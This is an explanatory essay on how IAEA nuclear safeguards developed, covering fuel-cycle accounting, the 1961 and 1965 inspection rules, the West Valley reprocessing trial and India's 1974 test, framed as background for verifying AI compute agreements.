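# How nuclear inspections widened from reactors to fuel-cycle plants, and the lessons for verifying AI compute

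## The nuclear fuel cycle and what inspectors measure

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, records and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material stays in permitted use. Its inspectors started with small reactors in the early 1960s. Over the following decades their work spread to the plants that make and treat nuclear fuel, and eventually to sites that governments had not declared. By 2024 the agency was applying safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This history is now a reference point for proposals to verify agreements on AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

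Safeguards exist because nuclear technology is dual-use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, notes that the reactions that give a bomb its force can also produce energy under control. Inspectors raise the risk that a government gets caught early, but they do not guard the material, and they cannot stop a government from openly building up a stock and then leaving the system. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, promises credible rather than absolute assurance.

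### From ore to fuel

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that takes uranium from the ground, through a reactor and into storage or reuse. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different atomic weights. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, whose nuclei split when neutrons of any energy strike them. The other 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Much of the cycle consists of changing that ratio or dealing with what happens to the uranium-238.

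*Mining* comes first, and a mill near the mine concentrates the ore into a crude oxide called yellowcake. Under the standard agreement that covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, the full safeguards procedures start only later, when the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Until then, the government mainly has to report exports and imports.

For enrichment, *conversion* plants then turn yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. For reactors that run on natural uranium, they make uranium dioxide instead.

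*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235 and leaves behind depleted uranium, the "tails". Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, but the same kind of equipment can enrich uranium well past that level, so a plant that makes reactor fuel could also make weapon material. In their guide to enrichment plants, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) therefore give inspectors the job of detecting both the removal of declared uranium and production that the operator never declared.

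In *fuel fabrication*, workers turn the enriched uranium into uranium dioxide powder, press it into pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes and fix the tubes together into a fuel assembly. This greatly changes the inspector's task, because a drum of powder can gain or lose a few hundred grams without looking any different, whereas a finished assembly is a single numbered object.

### Why a power reactor cannot separate its plutonium

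In the *reactor*, splitting uranium-235 nuclei release heat and neutrons. Some of the neutrons enter uranium-238 nuclei, which then decay in two steps into plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel, whatever the operator intends. Plutonium-239 is as suitable for a bomb as highly enriched uranium.

The plutonium forms inside the pellets, where it is mixed with leftover uranium and fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei. The pellets stay sealed in metal tubes. Power station staff can put an assembly into the core and take it out again, but they have no equipment for dissolving the fuel and extracting the plutonium, and the radiation would prevent anyone from doing this by hand. The assembly therefore leaves the core intact and goes into *spent fuel storage*, normally a deep pool of water at first.

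Extracting the plutonium takes a different kind of plant, called a *reprocessing* plant. Operators working by remote control behind heavy shielding cut up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium and uranium from the fission products. Civil programs do this to recycle the plutonium, which a fabrication plant can blend with uranium into mixed-oxide fuel for another reactor. After separation, radiation from the fission products no longer protects the plutonium.

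The IAEA's categories are slightly more cautious than this account suggests, because they count even the plutonium in spent fuel as "direct use material", which could be used in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. The agency then distinguishes irradiated from unirradiated material, because unirradiated material takes much less time and effort to convert. Leaving irradiated material aside, the civil fuel cycle yields material that is close to weapon-ready at two points: highly enriched uranium at an enrichment plant and separated plutonium at a reprocessing plant. Mixed-oxide fuel plants and some research reactors also hold such material, but they receive it from elsewhere.

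### How much material, and how soon

To plan inspections, the agency has to decide how large a loss of material matters. It measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is measured by the uranium-235 contained, and is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235. Roughly 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, as does about 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

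A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that people often misread it as the least material a bomb could contain. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, call the IAEA's values for weapon-usable material technically indefensible and want to divide them by about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to about 1 kg.

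If the critics are right, a loss below the agency's threshold could still be enough for a weapon. The main obstacle to changing the numbers is money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require the IAEA, which is already short of funds, to inspect about twice as often. That estimate is probably too simple, because the IAEA bases the timing of its checks mainly on how fast material could become a weapon component. It uses the significant quantity to set how large a loss those checks must be able to detect. A lower value would mainly require more precise measurements, which would also be expensive.

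The other half of the goal is timely detection, which means inspectors should notice a loss before the material could become part of a weapon. The agency starts from the conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal components. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the necessary plants exist, that engineers have tested the process, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready.

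| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

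These times help determine how often inspectors need to look. At an enrichment plant, Durst and colleagues give the goals as detecting the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within one month, and the diversion of 75 kg in low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium within one year. Inspectors can check a store of spent fuel less often than a store of separated plutonium, even when both contain the same number of kilograms.

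### Counting objects and measuring bulk material

Whether an inspector can meet such a goal depends heavily on the physical form of the material. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where all the material stays in whole, identifiable objects while it is on site. Inspectors count the assemblies, check their identification against the records, and take radiation readings to confirm that they contain what they should.

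Conversion, enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing plants are bulk facilities, where the material is loose powder, liquid or gas, or many small pieces, such as pellets, that nobody numbers individually. Inspectors cannot count this material, so they rely on weights, volumes and laboratory analysis of samples, each with some error. Many fabrication plants are a mixture, with powder at one end and finished assemblies at the other, and the agency can split such a plant into separate accounting areas.

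The bookkeeping is the same everywhere. The operator measures the material and keeps the accounts, the government reports them to Vienna, and inspectors check the records and make measurements of their own. At intervals, often once a year, the operator takes a complete physical inventory, and inspectors verify it. The agency calls the method material accountancy, and its central figure is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

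**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

"Receipts" here covers every increase, including plutonium that forms in a reactor, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including measured waste. The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be present, and the last term is the amount the operator finds.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 100 + 50 − 45 = 105 kg at the end, according to its records. If it finds 104 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 105 − 104 = 1 kg.

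Suppose first that the numbers refer to fuel assemblies in a storage pool. Then either an assembly is missing or the records are wrong, and inspectors can keep searching until they know which. In an item facility like this, MUF should be exactly zero.

A result of 1 is much harder to interpret when the material is plutonium in solution, measured in kilograms. The Office of Technology Assessment lists three possibilities: someone may have taken the material, it may still be in the plant but not have been measured, or it may all have been present and measured, with instrument error making some appear missing. A 1 per cent error in measuring the closing stock would be enough to produce the discrepancy in the example.

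The second possibility is common. Material settles in pipes, filters and process vessels, and the IAEA calls this material hold-up. Engineers can usually only estimate the amount from models. Cleaning recovers part of it, but some sticks to the walls of fixed piping and comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. A non-zero MUF is therefore normal in a bulk facility. It can also be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

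A small figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) does not prove that no material is missing, because a measurement error can offset a real loss. Analysts compare MUF with the uncertainty they expect from the plant's measurements. The statistics of this test became the central difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

This problem gets worse as plants get larger. If every number in the example were eight times larger, the same proportional error would give a MUF of 8 kg, a full significant quantity of plutonium. Ordinary measurement error would then be as large as the loss that inspectors are supposed to detect, even with equally accurate instruments. Reactors don't have this problem, because an extra thousand fuel assemblies would require more counting but wouldn't make inspectors less certain about each one.

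### Seals and cameras

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything on every visit, so they also try to preserve what they have already established. If they verify a container on Monday and can show on Friday that nobody has opened it since, they do not need to measure it again. The agency calls such an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

A seal is a tamper-indicating device. Nobody should be able to open a sealed container without breaking the seal or the container, though the seal does not keep anyone out. The simpler type is a single-use seal on a loop of wire or optical fibre, with a unique number and distinctive markings that inspectors can check later. The electronic type runs on a battery, monitors its own fibre-optic loop, logs each opening and closing, and protects the data with cryptography. With both types, inspectors have to examine the seal, how it was attached and the container,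 because someone could leave the seal intact and get in through a hole in the container.

Cameras and radiation sensors monitor facilities while inspectors are away, and can send data off-site if the state agrees. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, and nobody can count the fuel inside a closed core. Inspectors therefore leave the core under seal, rely on the record of how the operator last loaded it, and verify the fuel directly when the core next opens.

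Seals can break by accident and camera records can have gaps when no material is missing, so inspectors have to measure the material again to find out. That is easy with fresh fuel assemblies and hard with material that inspectors can no longer reach, so where verification is difficult the agency normally applies two independent measures. Camera surveillance produces no figure equivalent to MUF. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seals, surveillance and checks on plant design make safeguards better than measurement precision alone would suggest, but found it very difficult to say by how much.

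### Correctness and completeness

All of these methods start from a government's declaration and test whether it is *correct*, such as whether the 104 kg on the list is really there. They don't test whether it is *complete*, because material that was never recorded isn't counted in the MUF equation and an undeclared plant has no seals or cameras. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War exposed this gap. In its *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007), the IAEA maintained that its standard agreement with a state gives it the authority to verify both correctness and completeness. It acknowledged, however, that its tools for doing so are limited unless the state also accepts an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens access to information and places. Seventy-five states had both agreements in force in 2006. For 32 of them, the agency concluded that all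 nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 43, it reached that conclusion only for declared material and was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared.

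## The first inspection rules, 1959 to 1968

Doubts about how much inspectors can achieve are older than the IAEA. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of his senior officials, to propose how to control atomic energy. A board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public administrator, did most of the committee's work. The board began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but came to think that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as national governments ran the nuclear plants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

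*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that governments that owned dangerous plants would compete with one another, and that inspectors alone could not police that competition. It therefore proposed an international body that would own or run every activity that led to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium from which bombs can be made, and would license and inspect the rest. International ownership would also have made violations easier to recognise. Any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, so nobody would have had to judge what its owner meant to do with it.

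Bernard Baruch, an American financier, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union replied that governments should first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and only then discuss controls. A year later it proposed reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer, 1997) compares this proposal to the system that most states accepted two decades later, except that the Soviet version would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. Diplomats were still debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure when the first Soviet nuclear test ended the effort in 1949, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

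The IAEA grew out of a more modest idea, which President Eisenhower put to the United Nations in December 1953. Governments approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956. The Statute gave inspectors very wide rights. Buchler, an IAEA official, quotes the clause giving them access, as necessary for their work, "at all times to all places and data". But the agency could not make a government put a plant under safeguards. The inspectors' rights applied only if the agency had itself supplied or arranged the material or equipment, the parties to a deal between states had asked for safeguards, or a state had asked for them on its own activities.

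*The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) argues that governments knowingly gave up stronger controls. Analysts in the 1940s had considered inspection of nationally owned plants and rejected it as too weak. Governments in the 1950s adopted it anyway because they thought an imperfect system was better than none and would not accept one that required them to give up more sovereignty.

### A Japanese reactor and a European exemption

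The agency opened in 1957 with no inspectors and no inspection rules. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division. Egypt, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union and its allies supported the proposal. The Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the agency, rejected it 17 to 6. A month later the agency appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's first director.

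India and its supporters had a real grievance, because nobody was seriously proposing to send IAEA inspectors into the countries that had nuclear weapons or into Eastern Europe. The Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the agency, describes how developing countries came to see safeguards as a way for the great powers to limit their access to nuclear technology.

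Canada and Japan broke the deadlock by asking the agency to safeguard JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and the natural uranium fuel that Canada was in effect donating for it. Fischer, who worked for the agency for more than twenty years and is generally sympathetic to it, describes the request as a deliberate attempt to put the Statute's safeguards clauses into practice. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board voted 16 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to approve safeguards written for this one reactor. The debate also made it clear that the agency needed general rules, because it could not go through the same process for every small transfer of fuel.

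By then the IAEA had lost its most important potential client. In 1958 the United States negotiated a nuclear power agreement with EURATOM, the atomic energy organisation of the six countries that had founded the European Communities. The two sides wanted to build nuclear power stations with a total electrical capacity of 1,000 MW by the end of 1963. EURATOM would carry out the inspections itself, on principles modelled on the IAEA Statute, and promised only to consult the IAEA. Western Europe was then the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union planning to use nuclear power on a large scale.

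Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to President Eisenhower. The American representative on the Board warned Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also objected to giving EURATOM the right to inspect itself, because he thought other regions might set up their own organisations to avoid international inspectors.

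The State Department and the President overruled them to strengthen Western European institutions and tie West Germany into them. They could also point out that EURATOM already had a working safeguards system, while the IAEA had none. The agreement took effect in February 1959, and according to Fischer, the IAEA was excluded from most of Western Europe from then until 1978. He thinks the worst consequence was political. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country, and IAEA inspectors would now have no access to West Germany's nuclear industry. The Soviet Union therefore had no reason to help the agency build a good inspection system, and it sided with India and the other critics.

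### Rules for small reactors

The Board approved the first general rules on 31 January 1961, after two years of drafts and a committee of experts under the Norwegian scientist Gunnar Randers. Before the approval, 19 states at the General Conference had voted against a motion merely to take note of the text. People in the field usually call the rules INFCIRC/26, their number in the agency's series of public "information circulars".

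The IAEA's inspection rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 MW, the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. Tokai-1, the power station that Britain was selling to Japan, had a heat output of 585 MW. The rules therefore applied to research reactors and small prototypes, but not to the power stations that exporters were about to sell.

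Within that range, the agency examined and approved the design of a reactor, agreed on a system of records with the government, received regular reports, and sent inspectors. The rules tied the number of visits to measurement error. Between two inspections, the error in measuring the material that a reactor used or produced was not to exceed 0.2 kg of plutonium or its equivalent. A Board paper from the drafting, published by the National Security Archive, shows that India, despite its hostility to the system, joined France, Britain and the United States in proposing that figure.

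The rules turned this principle into a table, which allowed roughly one routine inspection a year for every 5 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a reactor used or could make. The table fits the principle if measurements are accurate to about 4 per cent, since 0.2 kg is 4 per cent of 5 kg. But the rules defined the "total possible error" as one standard deviation, and ordinary random errors would exceed that about a third of the time.

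The table allowed the agency at most six visits a year to a natural-uranium power reactor at the top of the range, and none to a very small research reactor.

A separate text, the Inspectors' Document of June 1961, regulated the inspectors. A government had to approve each inspector and could later withdraw its approval. If it kept rejecting the agency's candidates, the Director General could take the matter to the Board, but the document gave him no power to impose one. The agency normally had to give at least a week's notice of an inspection, stating who was coming, when and where they would arrive, and which items they wanted to see. The government could choose the inspectors' routes and their points of entry and exit, and could have officials accompany them.

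These conditions are hard to reconcile with access "at all times to all places". Fischer explains them by the attitude of governments in 1961, many of which were shocked at the idea of foreigners inspecting some of their most advanced research and industry. They feared disruption and espionage, and they resented that the leading nuclear countries would be exempt. The week's notice probably limited inspectors less at a reactor, where a missing fuel assembly would still be missing a week later, than at a plant that handles powder or liquid, where stocks change every day.

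The agency made its first inspection in 1962, when it checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. That year it also agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States offered three research reactors and a power reactor for inspectors to test their procedures on.

### The Soviet Union changes sides

The 100 MW limit soon became a problem for exporters. Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. In February 1963 the Board agreed, with no votes against, to prepare an extension of the rules to reactors of any size. India did not object this time, perhaps because it wanted the reactors.

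In June 1963 the Soviet representative, Vassily Emelyanov, joined the other Board members in provisionally approving the extension and calling for a general review of the safeguards system. He surprised the meeting by saying that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. After five years of Soviet opposition, probably nobody believed him, but the votes changed. The Board gave the extension final approval in February 1964.

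Fischer discusses three explanations for the change:

- Relations between Washington and Moscow improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and produced a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who took part in the negotiations on the Statute, considered this the main cause.
- The Soviet Union had given China extensive help with nuclear weapons, and the two countries then became enemies. The evidence for the extent of this help comes partly from the memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, whom Fischer calls an unreliable witness.
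- Moscow was worried about West Germany's growing nuclear programme and concluded that stronger international safeguards would serve its interests.

Fischer has no doubt that Germany was the underlying cause. That is a plausible motive, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany just as much in 1958, when it opposed safeguards, and in 1963 EURATOM was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of the country. Fischer says it was by no means certain then that they would ever get in. Something else must have persuaded Moscow that a better system was worth building in advance, and the break with China and the thaw with Washington both happened at about the right time. The three explanations together account for the change better than any one of them alone.

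The change made it much easier to write rules. Randers chaired a new working group, which replaced the notoriously obscure text of 1961 within a year. The Board gave the new rules final approval on 28 September 1965, and the IAEA published them as *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)*, or INFCIRC/66. The Board then extended them twice, both times unanimously.

| Document | Board approval | What it covered |
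|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | January 1961 | Reactors below 100 MW of heat, and small research facilities |
| INFCIRC/26, Addendum 1 | February 1964 | Reactors of any size |
| INFCIRC/66 | September 1965 | A rewritten system for reactors, with general procedures that could apply to other plants |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.1 | 1966 | Additional rules for reprocessing plants |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 | 1968 | Additional rules for conversion and fabrication plants |

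Exporters pressed countries to accept inspectors, which the agreed rules alone did not oblige them to do. The United States, followed by Britain, decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended nuclear cooperation agreements, except those with EURATOM. Every American partner except Japan objected at first. They knew and liked the American inspectors who had been checking their plants, and they did not want unknown officials who might come from a hostile country. But they depended on the United States for fuel and equipment, so they gave in.

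The number of safeguards agreements grew quickly. In September 1963 Japan agreed to put all its nuclear plants and fuel of American origin under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and eleven smaller installations. By mid-1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors but only four fuel-cycle plants, two of which were pilot reprocessing plants. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) uses the agency's declassified records to trace how safeguards moved from the margins of nuclear diplomacy to its centre over these years.

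### How the rules treated different plants

The agency needed a common unit to compare a reactor full of natural uranium with a plant full of plutonium. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) uses the *effective kilogram*, which weights each material roughly by its usefulness for a weapon:

- for plutonium, the weight in kilograms;
- for uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction;
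- for uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, which includes natural uranium, the weight multiplied by 0.0001;
- for more depleted uranium and for thorium, the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, although it contains 40 kg of uranium-235. A tonne enriched to 90 per cent counts as 1,000 × 0.9² = 810. Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as 1. Squaring the enrichment makes low-enriched uranium count for very little, which is reasonable if the state cannot enrich it further.

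The agency set the maximum number of routine inspections a year for a reactor according to the largest of three quantities: the stock of nuclear material on site, the amount passing through in a year, and the most plutonium or other fissile material the reactor could produce in a year. The maximum was zero for up to 1 effective kilogram, one for up to 5, two for up to 10, and one more for each further 5 effective kilograms, until it reached twelve. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors had a right of access at all times.

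The rules for other plants were much stricter. The agency could make two routine inspections a year at a reprocessing plant with an annual throughput of up to 5 effective kilograms, and could inspect a plant with a higher throughput at any time. Conversion and fabrication plants had the same threshold, based on their stock or annual input.

| Effective kilograms | Reactor | Reprocessing plant | Conversion or fabrication plant |
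|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 inspection a year | 2 inspections a year | 2 inspections a year |
| 28 | 6 inspections a year | At any time | At any time |
| 70 | At any time | At any time, normally with inspectors present continuously | At any time |

The agency could visit a reactor that made 28 kg of plutonium a year at most six times annually, but if a reprocessing plant separated the same 28 kg, inspectors could enter whenever they needed to. The difference makes sense because the reactor is an item facility and the reprocessing plant is a bulk facility. An inspector who visits every two months can still check a pool of spent fuel, but cannot reconstruct two months of liquid flows from a single visit.

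The right to inspect at any time also relaxed the requirement for a week's notice. Where the agency had this right, it could arrive unannounced to the extent that effective safeguards required, though it had to settle the procedure with the government in each agreement. The threshold for this right was low for fabrication plants, at just over 3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent.

The new text was weaker in one respect. In 1961 the agency had to approve a reactor's design, and one of its tests was that the reactor would not further any military purpose. From 1965 it could only review a design, and only to check that it could apply safeguards effectively, so it was no longer supposed to judge what a plant was for.

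### The trial at West Valley

IAEA inspectors had never worked in a reprocessing plant when the Board approved rules for inspecting one. They got their first chance at West Valley in New York State, where a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, had built a plant to reprocess spent fuel from power stations. One of its customers was the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, the power reactor the US government had offered for IAEA inspection. The safeguards on Yankee's plutonium continued after the fuel left the reactor, so the inspectors could follow it into the plant.

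The IAEA bulletin article *Extension des garanties au traitement du combustible* announced the inspection for 1966, but it took place in August and September 1967. *International Inspections in the U. S* (Downing, 1968), an account by a US Atomic Energy Commission official, confirms that a team of ten stayed at the plant while it processed the Yankee fuel. This was the agency's first use of resident inspectors, who remain at a plant instead of visiting it. They watched the operations, verified quantities, had samples analysed and, according to the IAEA at the time, did many calculations.

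The batch was about ten tons of low-enriched uranium fuel. Fischer reports that the inspectors tried out the procedures for accounting for all the declared material, and that less than 0.3 per cent of the throughput was unaccounted for.

That was a good result for a first attempt. In *Elargissement de l'expérience en matière de garanties*, the IAEA gave the plutonium from Yankee's fuel as about 100 kg a year. Fischer's figure is for all nuclear material, most of which was uranium, but if the same rate held for plutonium, up to 0.3 kg from a year's fuel would be unaccounted for. That is far below the 8 kg that the agency now counts as a significant quantity, but at the same rate, a plant that separated about 2,700 kg of plutonium a year could leave 8 kg unaccounted for.

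The trial also took place under unusually easy conditions. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had no reason to hide a few kilograms of plutonium from the inspectors. Ten inspectors concentrated on a single batch of fuel from a single reactor. The West Valley trial therefore showed that inspectors could follow the accounts of a reprocessing plant, but it did not test whether they would catch an operator who was trying to deceive them.

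Even this friendly inspection had to follow an awkward rule. In *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*, Sharpe (1968), an IAEA staff member, points out that the agreement with the United States put the plutonium under safeguards but covered the uranium only as far as the plutonium required. Both materials were in the same fuel and were dissolved in the same acid. Sharpe called the restriction unnatural and artificial.

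### What the rules left out

The problem at West Valley came from the basic design of these agreements, which are *item-specific*. Each one covers the plants, equipment and material it names, and the nuclear material that comes out of them, but not the whole country. Some of the other gaps were in the rules themselves, which any government could read.

The most important gap in the rules concerned enrichment. From 1961 the agency listed plants for separating isotopes among the "principal nuclear facilities" to which safeguards could apply. The Board later added special rules for reprocessing, conversion and fabrication, but none for enrichment, and it excluded isotope separation from the definition of a conversion plant. Safeguards at an enrichment plant would still have required design information, records and reports, but nobody had agreed how often inspectors could visit or what they could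 see.

The rules for inspecting reactors also left out enrichment. When the agency decided how often to visit a reactor, it had to consider whether the state had a reprocessing plant, but it did not have to consider whether the state could enrich the fresh fuel. This did little harm while few countries had enrichment plants. Governments agreed on how to inspect centrifuge plants only in the 1980s, through the Hexapartite Project.

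The system did not cover mines or ore-processing plants. The inspectors' accounts therefore began with the material that a government or its supplier had put under safeguards, and the agency had no independent figure for how much uranium the country had produced. A state with its own ore could produce undeclared uranium without creating a discrepancy in those accounts.

The rules also let governments have safeguards suspended when they sent spent fuel for reprocessing, the point at which the plutonium becomes most accessible. They could do this for up to 1 effective kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. For larger amounts, a government could place highly enriched uranium under safeguards as a substitute. If that uranium contained as much uranium-235 by weight as the spent fuel contained plutonium, the agency could suspend safeguards on the plutonium for up to six months.

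This was meant to let a country use a reprocessing plant outside the system. The total weight under safeguards stayed the same during the exchange, but by the agency's later standards the exchange was unequal. Eight kilograms of plutonium is one significant quantity, while 8 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is about a third of one. The agency would also have had no continuous record of the plutonium for up to six months.

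Plants that handled both safeguarded and unsafeguarded material posed a similar difficulty. If a reprocessing plant was under safeguards only because of the fuel it had received, the government and the agency could agree to restrict inspectors to the fuel store until the fuel moved into the rest of the plant. Inspections ended once the last of the safeguarded material had left. Safeguards could also end when the agreement that established them expired.

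All these gaps were small compared with the limit on what an agreement covered. A government could place an imported reactor under safeguards, comply with every rule, and still build another reactor with its own technology and uranium, and inspectors would have no right to see the second one. Even the government's promise about the imported reactor was loosely worded. It undertook not to use the reactor "to further any military purpose", but the text did not mention nuclear explosives that a government might describe as peaceful, as India described the device it tested in 1974.

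## India's 1974 test and the move to whole-state agreements

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokharan in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and IAEA inspectors had no right to enter it. Exporting governments reacted by tightening their terms for selling nuclear technology. In 1971 the IAEA's members had agreed on a new type of safeguards agreement that covers a whole country, but it was written for parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to join.

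### The CIRUS reactor

On 28 April 1956, Canada agreed to provide the reactor as part of the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, Canada paid for the design, manufacture and installation work done outside India and trained the operators. India provided the site, the labour and local materials, and promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The fuel could come from either country, and the two governments left the details until the reactor was nearly ready.

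The United States supplied the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so the reactor can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant. India also promised Washington that it would use the heavy water only for research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

Neither promise came with international inspection. The National Security Archive describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal, and the agreement was older than IAEA safeguards (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Less than three years later, Canada asked the agency to safeguard the JRR-3 reactor in Japan, but the terms for India were already fixed. CIRUS ran from 1960 to 2010.

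India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and it had one on the same site as the reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai. An American reconnaissance satellite photographed both in February 1966, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

Canada and the United States had several years' warning of the test. By 1968, Canadian officials were worried that India might be developing a nuclear device. Canadian experts told American diplomats that reactor fuel had been in the core briefly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kg a year (one and a half significant quantities), according to declassified telegrams reported in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

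In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and India disagreed. Schneider (1974) recalls this exchange in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, and concludes that the United States has "a problem" with India if the plutonium came from CIRUS. The plutonium's source was still an assumption that day, but later accounts, including Fischer's history of the IAEA, treat it as established.

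India said it had carried out a peaceful explosion, with possible uses in mining and earth-moving. This claim was less unusual in 1974 than it sounds now. During the negotiations for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, developing countries had asked for a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The treaty promised them that share but allowed only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make and set off the devices, because a device for digging a canal does not differ significantly from a bomb. India's argument therefore had some basis in the wording of its promises, but suppliers who accepted it would have had to rely entirely on India's intentions.

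Pakistan raised the test at the IAEA Board in June 1974. Every governor who spoke, apart from India's, expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning the test. India's governor said his country had broken no agreement, while Canada held that it had broken the one from 1956. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a study from about 1977 by the American consultancy Stieff Research and Development Co., reports that the failure of the United States and the Soviet Union to take a strong position deeply affected the agency's staff. India did lose much of the foreign technical help its civil nuclear programme depended on because of the test, the National Security Archive notes.

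### Weak terms and an Indian-built plant

The IAEA had not been applying safeguards to either the reactor or the plutonium, so it was unfair of some critics to take the test as proof that IAEA safeguards did not work. The test did expose two different weaknesses, which are easy to confuse because India used both.

Canada and the United States had sold to India without inspections, an agreed definition of "peaceful", or an enforceable veto over reprocessing. If they had put CIRUS under the agency's later item-specific rules (INFCIRC/66), inspectors would have counted the fuel and followed it into the Trombay plant, as they followed the Yankee fuel into West Valley. India could then have used the plutonium only by deceiving the inspectors or openly defying them.

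Even then, India would presumably have denied that its explosion furthered "any military purpose", the phrase used in item-specific agreements. The IAEA addressed this in 1975 while negotiating an agreement with Spain, which had not yet joined the NPT. The Spanish did not want to be the first to accept new wording, so they kept the old phrase and confirmed in an exchange of letters that it ruled out every kind of nuclear explosive. From then on, the agency wrote the ban into the text of each such agreement.

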